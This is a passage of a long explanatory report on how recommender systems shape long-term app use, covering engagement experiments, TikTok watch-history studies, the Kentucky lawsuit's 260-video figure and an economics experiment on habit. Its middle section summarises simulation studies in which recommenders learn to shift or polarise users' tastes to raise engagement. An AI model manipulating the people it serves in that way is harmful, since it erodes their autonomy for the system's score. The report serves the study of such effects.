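*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who were wary of this kind of inference. They expected confounding, because people with more free time both use an app more now and remain users for longer. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on observed behaviour often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. One participant pointed out that a predictor can also stop working once a company acts on it. If activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day seven. The notification will raise the early figure but may not raise the later one.

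### Effects that take months to appear

Changes in ranking affect the number of daily users slowly. The workshop's participants said that on social media the effect takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it grows along a smooth curve, a two-week test would detect little more than a quarter of it, and most industry tests last two weeks or less. In a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied, the number of daily viewers rose, and the effect kept growing for more than four months.

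RLUR's hundred-day climb looks similar, but it has two possible causes that the published results can't separate. Users may have been gradually changing their behaviour, and the program was still learning, so the feed was changing too.

Effects can also shrink over time. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, daily users initially rose by 7%, but more than a year later the gain was 2.5%.

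It is rarer for an effect to change direction. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected mostly involve the quality of what people see:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.
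- Facebook cut notifications down to the relevant ones. Time spent fell at first and was higher after a year.
- Facebook also removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from one group's feeds. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everybody else.

These cases suggest that not everything that holds people's attention this week will make them heavy users next year. Clickbait, for example, seems to hold attention briefly but make heavy use less likely later. The cases also give companies a commercial reason to optimise for return visits rather than clicks, which would give some users a better feed. But people can still end up spending more time on a better feed than they want to, because they return to it more often.

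The evidence on light users is incomplete. A person who opens an app twice a month may not appear in a one-week test, so short tests contain too many frequent users. Longer tests would include more light users, but companies mostly reserve them for major changes, and few publish the results.

### Could such a system change what people like?

A recommender that is rewarded for future use could also succeed by changing its users so that they are easier to retain. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible*. He claimed that algorithms designed to maximise clicks make people more predictable, that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and that the algorithms had therefore helped push people towards extremes.

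Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can score higher by making better predictions or by having users who are easier to predict. It can make its users easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away the people it predicts badly. Whether it does either depends on how it learns. A system trained only on the response to the current item is not rewarded for changing what the user will do next week, so the incentive exists but does not affect training.

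That protection is fragile. Krueger and colleagues tested it with a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn. A program trained only to maximise its score on the current turn should never cooperate, and under ordinary training programs almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation became common, because programs that had cooperated a turn earlier had higher scores when the selection took place.

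The same selection process made a toy news recommender more accurate, and it also made the simulated readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers had programmed these readers to become more interested in a topic every time they saw an article about it. The experiment therefore shows that selection can amplify such changes, but not that they happen to real readers. It is still relevant to companies whose ranking models optimise only for immediate results, because a platform that tests many versions for several weeks and keeps the best one is also selecting on delayed results.

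RLUR is a long-term recommender, not a short-sighted one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds on simulated people. Each person's taste was a direction on a circle, and people in some regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The short-sighted recommender scored 5.71 for engagement and the long-term one 7.49, which it reached by moving nearly everybody's tastes to the same spot.

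The researchers also scored the chosen items against the tastes that people had started with. The short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08. They then trained a long-term recommender that lost points for pulling tastes away from where they began, or from where they would have drifted if recommendations had been random. Its engagement score was 5.28, about 30% lower than without the penalty, but it scored 6.21 against the original tastes. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they write that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

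In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a more specific strategy. Their recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, posts from the opposing side made users more loyal to their own side, an effect that some studies of social media have found.

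The program learned to test what the user liked, then show mostly posts from the opposing side, and in the second half switch to posts the user agreed with. Each opposing post reduced its expected clicks by about 0.3. Seven of them would reduce expected clicks by 2.1, which the program would recover over 15 later posts if the user's chance of clicking rose from 40% to 54%. It showed centrist posts to centrist users, whom it had no way to polarise.

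A much simpler program, which tried sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one, got almost as many clicks without manipulating people. This suggests that manipulation adds little to what a system can gain by giving people what they already like. But the learning program still settled on manipulation every time the researchers retrained it.

The main sceptical reply was the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* by Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones did. He argued that changing people is hard, so any benefit from doing so would be lost in random noise and the much larger benefit of serving their present tastes. A commenter added that extreme content gets clicks immediately, so an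 algorithm optimising only for the next click would also promote it, and people might become more extreme as a side effect.

The point about noise is weaker for large platforms, since Kuaishou can detect a 0.01% change in retention. RLUR's design supports the reply better. The program can adjust only eight weights, based on summary statistics and three recent requests, so it cannot plan a sequence of posts that would gradually polarise someone. But it could learn that a higher weight on comments brings certain users back sooner. If arguments attract comments, those users would see more arguments, even if nobody at Kuaishou intended it.

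A system can also increase use without changing anyone's tastes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they may keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. Freitas-Groff makes a related distinction between changing what people want and telling them about something new. A person who discovers a woodworking channel may watch fifty more of its videos because they always liked that sort of thing. The simulations can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers decide in advance how tastes change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) criticises recent models of this kind for thin psychological foundations and implausible predictions.

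Pinterest's reward for new interests comes closer to a test on real people. Its engineers wanted people to use the site for more things because they believed this would keep them coming back. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. A recommender with a retention goal can therefore shift what people engage with, at least slightly, and here it broadened their interests. But people in the test group also saw more unfamiliar Pins, so they may just have had more chances to click on them.

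Freitas-Groff suggested giving one group a recommender and withholding it from another, then putting both groups in the same environment and comparing their behaviour. Pinterest could do something similar by ending the test and showing everyone the same feed. If the difference in interests disappeared at once, the reward had changed only what people saw. If it lasted for months, the reward had changed the people too, though it would still be unclear whether they had acquired new tastes or discovered old ones.

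## The Washington Post's watch histories: light users over five months

Companies' A/B tests compare groups and seldom show how the same light users behave from month to month. In October 2025, The Washington Post published figures that show this for TikTok in "How TikTok keeps its users scrolling for hours a day". The article used the same viewing histories as the Post's analysis of how hard it is to get rid of some topics.

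About 1,100 readers gave the Post their TikTok watch histories. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* describes a database of roughly 15 million videos that TikTok showed them over six months of 2024. The analysis of daily use covered about 800 Americans. Pasricha, who described the Post's chart for the Center for Data Innovation, says the Post ranked these users from least to most active at the start of the period. "Light" and "heavy" therefore refer to how much people watched at the start relative to the other volunteers.

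### Twice as many visits

Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, reports that light users watched for 32 minutes a day at first, 45 minutes after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours a day. Gallagher doesn't give the cut-offs between the groups.

The first three rows below are the reported averages, and the last two are calculated from them. For example, 32 minutes is 1,920 seconds, which at one swipe every 15.1 seconds gives about 127 videos.

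| | Light users, start | Light users, five months | Heavy users, start | Heavy users, five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 32 | 71 | about 240 | about 240 |
| Openings a day | 4 | 8 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Seconds between swipes | 15.1 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Videos a day | 127 | 330 | about 1,260 | about 1,430 |
| Minutes per opening | 8 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

The calculated rows are rough because they use group averages as if they described one typical person. Still, they show that nearly all of the light users' extra time came from opening TikTok more often. The number of visits doubled, while a typical visit grew by only about a minute. A recommender trained to shorten the gap between visits, like Kuaishou's, could produce this pattern, but so could friends who had started sending each other videos.

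Even at the start, a light user would watch 260 videos in just over two days. TikTok's internal documents link that number to forming a habit. By the end, light users were watching about 332 videos a day, the average in the study by Masood and colleagues.

But 71 minutes is still far below four hours. Light users' daily average rose by 17 minutes between the first month and the fifth, and at that rate they would need more than three years to reach four hours. So the typical light user did not become a heavy one within five months, although some individuals may have. The average would also have risen to 71 minutes if just under one in five light users had gone from 32 minutes to four hours and the rest had not changed.

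### Why a quiet first week matters

Sorting people by how much they watch at the start misclassifies those who are having an unusual week. Suppose 300 people have habits that never change. A hundred of them always watch for 30 minutes a day. Each of the other 200 is equally likely to watch for 30 or 90 minutes a day in any given week. In the first week, half of these 200 watch for 30 minutes a day, so a researcher counts them as light users along with the 100 people who always do.

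| Group, by use in week 1 | People | Week 1 | Week 2 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 200 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Heavy | 100 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone | 300 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In later weeks, half of the light group still watches for 30 minutes, and the other half returns to its usual average of 60, so the group's average rises to 45 even though nobody's habits have changed. The heavy group's average falls for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

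Regression to the mean can produce very large changes in real data. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) describes chronically ill members of a health plan during two years when it had no programme for their conditions. The cheapest fifth of patients cost less than $300 each in the first year and between $4,700 and $8,000, depending on the illness, in the second. The most expensive fifth fell from $20,000 or more to $10,000 or less. If the plan had run a programme for its costliest patients during that time, the programme would have appeared very successful even if it had no effect.

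Regression to the mean can also look like a psychological effect. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, then rate them again half an hour later. In between, the researchers told the students that other students' average ratings were on the screen but that they wouldn't be able to see them. A standard analysis still found that the students had moved towards these unseen ratings. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces that had started with similar ratings.

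### How much of the rise regression could explain

In the 300-person example, the light group's whole rise happens in one step, right after the week used for sorting. The Post's light users gained 13 minutes in the first week, about three minutes a week over the rest of the first month, and then about one minute a week. Regression to the mean is most likely to have affected the first jump. A cautious reader could exclude that jump and measure from 45 minutes, which makes the rise to 71 minutes 58% rather than 122%.

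Even the later rise could include some regression to the mean, because a quiet spell can last longer than a week. A student might avoid TikTok during two months of exam revision, and a new job might keep somebody busy until the summer. Because these spells end at different times, the group's average rises gradually.

The heavy users provide another test, since regression should pull them down. For data that follow a bell curve, Linden's formula amounts to this:

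expected change = (1 − r) × (overall average − group's starting average)

Here r is the correlation between people's use at the start and their use later. It is 1 if everyone stays exactly as far above or below the average as before, and 0 if early use does not predict later use. *Changing or stable?* measured adolescents' social media use in two three-week periods. The average hardly changed, but r was only 0.51, so many individuals had moved up or down.

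If r was also 0.51 for the Post's volunteers, and they averaged 90 minutes a day overall at the start, regression to the mean alone would raise light users' viewing by 28 minutes, most of the 39-minute rise. But it would also cut heavy users' viewing by about 74 minutes, to well under three hours, and their viewing actually stayed near four hours.

Regression combined with a general rise in use could account for the changes in both groups. If everybody's viewing grew by 31% and r was 0.62, regression would take light users from 32 minutes to 54, and the general rise would take them to 71. Heavy users would fall from 240 minutes to 183 through regression, and the general rise would return them to 240. If everybody instead gained the same number of minutes, regression would account for only 11 of the light users' 39 extra minutes. Regression could therefore explain anything from just over a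 quarter of the light users' rise to more than half of it, though both calculations depend on the assumed average of 90 minutes.

Regression to the mean could still explain the rise among light users, even though heavy users' use stayed flat. Heavy users may be very consistent, while light and moderate users keep changing places. Light users' use would then rise, moderate users' would fall, and heavy users' would stay level. The average across all 800 people would settle the question, because regression to the mean cannot change it. The Post's award entry for the project describes users increasing their use throughout the study, which suggests that the overall average rose.

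Regression also can't easily explain the change in swiping speed. Heavy users started out swiping faster than light users, so regression should have slowed them down, if it affected them at all. Instead they sped up by 11%, and light users by 15%. Heavy users were watching about 13% more videos in the same four hours. They may have become less patient, or TikTok may have been showing everybody shorter videos.

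### Who volunteered, and what TikTok recorded

The volunteers handed over histories that TikTok had already recorded, so they could have noticed a rise in their own use before deciding to take part. Somebody who has just realised how much they use TikTok has more reason to answer a newspaper's appeal than somebody who has deleted the app. If people volunteer when their use is unusually high, their earlier use will tend to be lower. This is regression to the mean in reverse, and it would make average use rise even across the whole sample.

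Very few people donate their data even when researchers pay them. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* reports that, in an online panel in Germany, 5.8% of TikTok users donated their histories in 2024 and 7.2% of those still taking part did so in 2025. Of the 49 people who donated TikTok data the first time, 41 did not donate again. The Post's 1,100 volunteers are a large group by the standards of this research, but the group's size does not make it more typical of TikTok's users.

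Part or all of the 31% general rise in the calculation above could also be seasonal. The histories cover six months of 2024, and people may watch more as the evenings get darker or when school is out. A full year of histories would help to check this, since a seasonal rise should reverse.

iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) notes that TikTok's archive doesn't include how long people watched each video. Researchers can estimate this from the times at which videos started. If someone's videos started at 9:00:00, 9:00:12 and 9:00:40, they watched the first for 12 seconds and the second for 28. If the next one started at 10:30, they clearly took a break, but the archive doesn't show when the break began. Researchers therefore treat gaps longer than a chosen cut-off as breaks, and often leave out the last video of each visit.

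That rule slightly understates the growth in use. A person who makes eight visits a day instead of four loses four more videos from the total, which at 12.9 seconds each is less than a minute. That error is too small to explain the rise from 32 minutes to 71. The number of openings is more sensitive to the cut-off, because a short cut-off can split one visit into two when someone pauses for a long time to read comments.

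Even if the whole rise in watch time were real, the Post couldn't attribute it to the recommender, because it had no comparison group using a different kind of feed. Researchers have made that comparison on Facebook, Instagram and X.

### An older study without the sorting problem

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) also found rising use, averaged over all participants rather than light users alone. The study collected 9.2 million video views from 347 people, recruited through Twitter and Facebook advertisements in early 2022. Just over half lived in Africa and about a third in North or Central America, and 91% were 34 or younger.

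The researchers counted each person's first recorded day as day 1. On average, users watched 107 videos a day at the start and more than 200 a day after day 80. Average viewing time rose from 29 minutes a day to more than 50 by day 120. The number of videos grew faster than the viewing time, so these users came to spend less time on each video, as the Post's volunteers did later.

Regression to the mean from sorting users can't explain this, because Zannettou and colleagues didn't sort anyone. A seasonal effect is also less likely, because people's first days fell on different dates. Fewer histories covered the later days, which could have left only the keenest users in the average, but the roughly 90 people with 120 days of data showed the same pattern. Use also rose in every region the researchers examined.

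Part of the rise could come from how the team counted days. They left out days when a person didn't open TikTok, so "day 80" means the eightieth day of use. Someone who switches from 30 minutes every day to 60 minutes every other day would appear to double their viewing, even though their weekly total is the same. The team excluded the gaps because days of zero viewing would have lowered the averages, and left studying the gaps for later work.

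Everyone who took part was still using TikTok, so the sample also excluded people who had quit. The researchers rejected histories that spanned less than three months, to discourage people from opening accounts just for the payment. As in the study by Masood and colleagues, the absence of people who quit could make rising use look more common than it is among everyone who joins.

Zannettou and colleagues also measured how often people watched a video to the end. They expected this share to rise over time if the feed was getting better at choosing videos, but it stayed at about 45% throughout. The share of videos people liked did rise, from 6% to 12% for videos from accounts they didn't follow and from 12% to 18% for videos from accounts they did.

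These results are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that better predictions make each video more watchable and so keep people on the app longer. The researchers suggest that people may become pickier as their feeds improve. Someone with limited time might abandon a decent cooking video because they expect a better one next, so the share of finished videos would stay flat even as the feed got better. Finishing a short video is also a noisy signal, and the prediction task may simply be hard.

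The researchers also suggest that TikTok may deliberately mix in videos that people will skip, because this keeps people coming back. They compare this to the mechanisms behind gambling but have no evidence that TikTok does it on purpose. A less sinister explanation is that TikTok adds unfamiliar videos to prevent boredom, a fear expressed in its 2021 document, and people inevitably skip some of them.

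### Starting from a person's first day

Neither study reliably shows what happens when someone first joins TikTok. The Post's light users might have had accounts for years, and Zannettou and colleagues couldn't tell which of their participants were new. Later researchers have had even less viewing history to study, because TikTok gave the participants in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) only the last 180 days, and the donors in Germany typically three months. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a commentary on TikTok and eating disorders, suggests collecting data from new users, which might show how the feed responds to them from the beginning.

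YouTube's records go back to the day a person opened their account. Analysis & Numbers' *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a report for a Danish government centre, used 71 donated YouTube histories, some covering more than a decade. Average viewing was 36 minutes a day before YouTube launched Shorts, its short-video feature, in 2021. It later reached 70 minutes. People who saw more Shorts also spent longer on the site.

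This rise took place over years, while the donors were growing up. Their median age was 20 when they took part, so many were in their early teens when the period began, and teenagers tend to get more control over their phones as they get older. To separate the effect of Shorts from that of age, the researchers could compare 16-year-olds before and after the launch. The same report had only one year of TikTok viewing history, too little to trace growth. The heaviest tenth of TikTok users watched an average of 895 videos a day, and the lightest tenth watched 52.

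Uttara Ananthakrishnan and Saharsh Agarwal studied what changes when people take up TikTok, using data that devices record automatically instead of survey answers. According to the University of Washington Foster School of Business, where Ananthakrishnan works, theirs is the first study to establish that adopting TikTok causes changes in overall screen time and sleep, largely among the app's heaviest users. Measuring all screen time has an advantage over watch histories, which can't show whether an extra half hour on TikTok replaced half an hour on Instagram. But the effect of adopting TikTok can't be attributed to the recommender alone, because it also includes the effects of the app's other features, such as notifications and messages from friends.

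Moving from light to very heavy use seems fairly uncommon among adolescents, at least for social media as a whole. *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* groups about 9,500 young Americans by how their use changed over several years. About 43% stayed below an hour a week, and 44% gradually increased their use to around seven hours a week, or an hour a day. Another 7% increased their use sharply, to a peak of 25 hours a week. That is more than three and a half hours a day, close to the use of the Post's heavy users.

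## TikTok's internal figure of 260 videos

The claim that TikTok hooks people after 260 videos, or 35 minutes, comes from a single lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024). It was one of the suits that 14 attorneys general filed in October 2024 after investigating the company for more than two years. The *Complaint* quotes an internal TikTok presentation that contains the number 260, but Kentucky's lawyers calculated the 35 minutes themselves.

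Both figures were supposed to stay confidential. The states had signed confidentiality agreements with the company, so Kentucky's lawyers blacked out the passages based on TikTok's documents, but they left the text underneath in the file. A Kentucky Public Radio reporter told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the first thing she tried, copying and pasting into a new document, made all of it readable. The blacked-out material came to about 30 pages. A judge sealed the complaint the day after Kentucky filed it, but reporters already had copies.

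### What TikTok counted and what Kentucky concluded

The presentation was about increasing retention. One chart in it traces a new user's path to becoming an "activated user" in three steps:

- **Setup moment:** the person watches a first video.
- **Aha moment:** the person watches more than 20 videos on the first day and experiences the feed's personalisation.
- **Habit moment:** the person watches more than 260 videos in the first week and starts "to form a habit of coming to TikTok regularly".

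Kentucky's lawyers argue that TikTok therefore knows 260 videos are enough to "hook an average user". They add that videos can be as short as eight seconds and conclude that a user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. Their arithmetic is correct (260 × 8 seconds is 34 minutes and 40 seconds), but they assume that every video takes eight seconds and leave out the week over which TikTok counted the videos. The table below compares that assumption with the pace of the Post's volunteers at the start of their records.

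| Pace | Seconds per video | Time for 260 videos | Minutes a day over a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's assumption | 8 | 35 minutes | 5 |
| The Post's heavy users | 11.4 | 49 minutes | 7 |
| The Post's light users | 15.1 | 65 minutes | 9 |

So a new user could reach the habit moment by watching for nine minutes a day. Even the lightest-using tenth of the Danish volunteers watched 52 videos a day, or 364 a week. If 260 videos in a week were enough to addict the average person, almost everybody who uses TikTok regularly would be addicted.

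The word "addicted" also comes from Kentucky's complaint. Addiction involves harm and loss of control, which a habit such as checking the weather every morning need not. The complaint also applies the threshold to under-18s, although the chart covers new users of all ages.

News reports blurred these differences. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) attributed the addiction claim to Kentucky's investigators. Two days later, *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) used the subheading "You can be 'addicted' in under 35 minutes, or 260 videos". An Associated Press report on KSL, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, kept TikTok's term "habit moment" but said it could happen in under 35 minutes.

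### How a growth team finds a threshold

Kentucky's lawyers don't explain how TikTok arrived at 260. Growth teams, which try to get more people to join an app and stay, usually find such numbers by looking for the early behaviour that best separates people who stay from those who leave.

Suppose 1,000 people join an app in the same week. A month later, 400 are still using it and 600 have stopped. The app's team looks up how many videos each person watched in their first week, then tries different cut-offs. The figures here are invented.

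| Cut-off in first week | Stayers above it | Leavers above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 videos | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 260 videos | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| 600 videos | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

A cut-off of 100 videos includes nearly all the stayers but also half the leavers. Raising it to 600 excludes almost all the leavers but also most of the stayers. The team picks 260 because it has the largest gap. Of the 420 people above it, 300 (71%) stayed, compared with 100 (17%) of the 580 below it.

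In this example the chance of staying rises steadily with the number of videos watched. Some cut-off will always best separate the people who stayed from those who left, so nothing special has to happen at the 260th video. A quarter of the people who stayed never reached 260. A different definition of staying, such as being active after three months, might produce a different number.

### Would more watching make people stay?

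The gap between 71% and 17% could exist even if watching had no effect on whether people stay. For example, one new user might have three close friends who send her TikToks every day, while another installs the app to see one recipe. Because of her friends, she watches 400 videos in her first week and is still using the app a month later. He watches 40 and leaves. If he were persuaded to watch 260, he still wouldn't have her reason to stay.

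Watching videos may well have some effect of its own. Each video gives TikTok more data to learn from, and people who open an app repeatedly can start to open it automatically. But Vombatkere and colleagues' measure of personalisation levels off after about 100 videos, so personalisation would more easily explain an effect at 100 videos than at 260.

TikTok could run an A/B test to find out whether passing 260 videos makes users more likely to stay. It could randomly give some new users a first week without adverts, which should get more of them past the threshold. Suppose this raises the share who pass from 42% to 52%. If passing the threshold explained the whole gap in retention, the extra tenth of users would go from a 17% chance of staying to a 71% chance, and retention in the whole group would rise from 40% to about 45%. If the users who pass were only those already more likely to stay,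 retention would remain at 40%. A result in between would mean that watching explains part of the gap.

The comparison has to include everyone in both groups. Comparing only the people who passed 260 videos would bring back the original problem, because they chose to watch that much.

Even a rise to 45% wouldn't show that reaching the threshold makes people stay, since they might stay because they enjoyed a week without adverts. A second test could cap new users at 35 videos a day, so that nobody watched more than 245 in the first week, though the cap might annoy some people into leaving. If the advert-free week increased retention greatly but viewing only slightly, or if the cap made no difference to retention, the threshold would be much less likely to be a cause.

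Neither test would show whether people became addicted.

### What the documents say about compulsive use

Other internal documents do discuss loss of control. The phrase "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" appears in Kentucky's complaint, in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) and in the Nebraska Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents*. The states are quoting the same TikTok material, so these are not three separate findings.

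Massachusetts traces the phrase to a 2021 strategy document on digital wellbeing, which lists compulsive use as a "user problem". Kentucky quotes more of the sentence, including its claim that users need better tools to understand and manage their use. The employees were arguing for changes to the product, and the quoted passages contain no definition of compulsive use or estimate of how many people it affects. "Rampant" is therefore evidence that some staff were worried, but not of how common the problem was.

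All three states also quote an internal statement that compulsive use "correlates with" worse memory, analytical skills and empathy, and with more anxiety. Massachusetts quotes another internal passage that links very similar problems to "heavy phone and internet use" in general, so TikTok's staff were probably summarising outside research rather than reporting measurements of their own users.

TikTok did measure how much teenagers used the app. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, 34% of users aged 13 to 17 averaged more than two hours a day and 10% averaged more than four. They opened the app more than 16 times a day on average. Among those aged 13 to 15, 19% used it between midnight and 5 a.m. These figures establish heavy use, and the last one suggests lost sleep, but they don't measure how many of the teenagers had tried to cut down.

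TikTok's surveys address that question more directly. In February 2020 the company asked more than 2,300 users how strongly they agreed with the statement "I spend too much time on TikTok", and the average answer was 4.0 out of 5. In another internal survey, only 23% reported spending too much time on the app, though 50% mentioned managing their time as an issue. The wording may explain much of the difference, since agreeing with a complaint is easier than raising it unprompted.

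In 2022, a wellbeing team at TikTok recommended offering a feed that wasn't personalised, to reduce compulsive use, and marked the idea as high priority. Massachusetts alleges that Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, blocked it because of its "negative business impact", after hearing from the legal and monetisation teams. This is the allegation that bears most directly on the recommender. The state's lawyers write that TikTok's research showed such a feed could reduce compulsive use, but they don't describe the research. An experiment could help show how much compulsive use comes from personalisation, while a survey or a review of other people's studies would be much weaker evidence.

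### The test of the 60-minute limit

TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for under-18s in March 2023. After an hour, a reminder asks whether the teenager is ready to close the app. According to Massachusetts' lawyers, the message gives the passcode for continuing, 1234, above a large red button marked "Return to TikTok". Entering the code once turns the reminder off for the rest of the day. TikTok considered making teenagers create their own code but decided this would cause too much "friction".

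According to the Kentucky Attorney General, an experiment found that the reminder cut teenagers' average use from 108.7 minutes a day to 107.2, a fall of 1.4%. TikTok had been prepared to accept a fall of up to 10%, about 11 minutes, and planned to revisit the design if the fall was larger. None of TikTok's three measures of success for the tool was reducing time on the app. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

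The average includes teenagers who stopped before the hour was up and never saw the reminder. If half of all the teenagers saw it, and the others didn't change their use, those who saw it would have cut theirs by about three minutes, which is still small. But the experiment tested a message that takes a few seconds to dismiss, so it doesn't show what an enforced limit would do. A reminder after an hour also comes too late to affect most light use. The Post's light users still averaged under an hour a day after a month, so someone at that average wouldn't have seen it.

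An executive agreed that a wider set of screen-time tools could reduce viewing time among minors and "excessive users" by up to 5%, as long as retention, the rate at which users return to the app, didn't suffer. An internal A/B analysis found that the tools had no effect on retention. It also found that minors responded little to them, which TikTok's staff attributed to minors' lack of "executive function to control their screen time".

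### TikTok's reply

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, told Allyn and colleagues that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to the company's safeguards, including the default time limit and a feature that links parents' accounts to their children's. TikTok made the same objection in January 2025 in a Utah case about its livestreaming feature, according to Route Fifty's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used to groom children* (2025).

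The objection is partly justified. News reports quoted an employee's remark that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent", but left out the next part, where the employee said the tools should improve users' experience and satisfaction. However, the employee then named daily users and retention as the final aim. The second article by Allyn and colleagues also combines the remark with the line about public trust, as if one person had said both, although Kentucky's lawyers cite separate documents for them.

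The claim that the 260-video presentation is outdated is less convincing. Kentucky's lawyers cite the same presentation for an estimate of the state's TikTok users in mid-2022, so it was probably about two years old when they sued. The default time limit, one of the safeguards Haurek listed, cut use by a minute and a half in TikTok's own test.

The states still have to prove their allegations. A judge refused to dismiss Nebraska's case in January 2025, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *TikTok Lawsuit Will Proceed in Lancaster County District Court* (2025). Minnesota and Hawaii sued later that year. The newest suit, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Statutory Relief* (2026), relies on some of the same documents and also names the joint venture that took over the American app's algorithm. A trial could make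 the full presentation public, including how TikTok chose the figure of 260.

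## How use becomes habit: the Digital Addiction experiment

TikTok's employees believed that people who watch enough videos in their first week start to form a habit. One way to test this kind of claim is to change how much people use an app, remove the cause of the change, and measure how much of the change remains. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in *Digital Addiction* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) by paying people to use social media less.

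"Digital Addiction" uses "addiction" in an economist's sense, not as a medical diagnosis, to mean habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something now makes a person want more of it later. A self-control problem means that people use more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. Either can occur without the other: someone learning the guitar may want to play more each month without losing control, and someone who always eats one biscuit too many in meetings may not want more biscuits next month.

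### The people, the apps and the two treatments

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram adverts in March and April 2020. The adverts reached 3.3 million people and didn't mention phones or social media, so they shouldn't have particularly attracted people who were worried about their use. Participants had to be 18 to 64, live in the United States and have an Android phone. After screening and quality checks, the researchers analysed data from 1,933 people, who were younger, better educated and more likely to be women than American adults overall.

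All participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that checked every five seconds what was on the screen. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. Participants initially spent 153 minutes a day on these six, nearly half of their phone time.

The team assigned two treatments at random and independently, so some people got both and some got neither. A quarter of participants could earn $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Over the 20 days that counted, that came to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. The researchers told people about the payment three weeks before it began.

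The other treatment, which 60% of participants received, let them set a daily time limit on any app. A new or changed limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise one in the middle of a session. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then extend the limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. People didn't have to set limits and weren't paid to, but the surveys encouraged them to choose limits that matched the use they had described as ideal.

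### What remained after the payments stopped

| Three-week period | Effect of the payment on daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payment | −5 minutes |
| During the payment | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

After the payments ended, the people who had been paid still used the apps less than the comparison group, which suggests that their earlier, heavier use had contributed to their later use. If use weren't habit-forming, the effect should have ended with the payments, because someone who skips Instagram at lunch only to earn $2.50 an hour would then have no reason to keep skipping it. The 39% cut also suggests that people didn't value much of their scrolling highly, since they gave it up for $2.50 an hour.

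The experiment doesn't show what kind of habit this was. Opening the apps may have stopped being automatic. Allcott and colleagues also mention learning and forgetting, and online friendships that fade when neglected. The recommender could have contributed too. Three weeks of lighter use would leave it with less recent behaviour to learn from, which might have made the feed less appealing.

Participants predicted quite accurately that the effect would last, but they barely acted on it. Cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier, and the researchers calculate that people who took full account of this would have reduced their use by 16 minutes a day before the payment began. Participants reduced it by two minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, when it made most sense to prepare. So people can know that an app is habit-forming and still ignore this when deciding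 whether to open it.

### Why wanting a limit suggests a self-control problem

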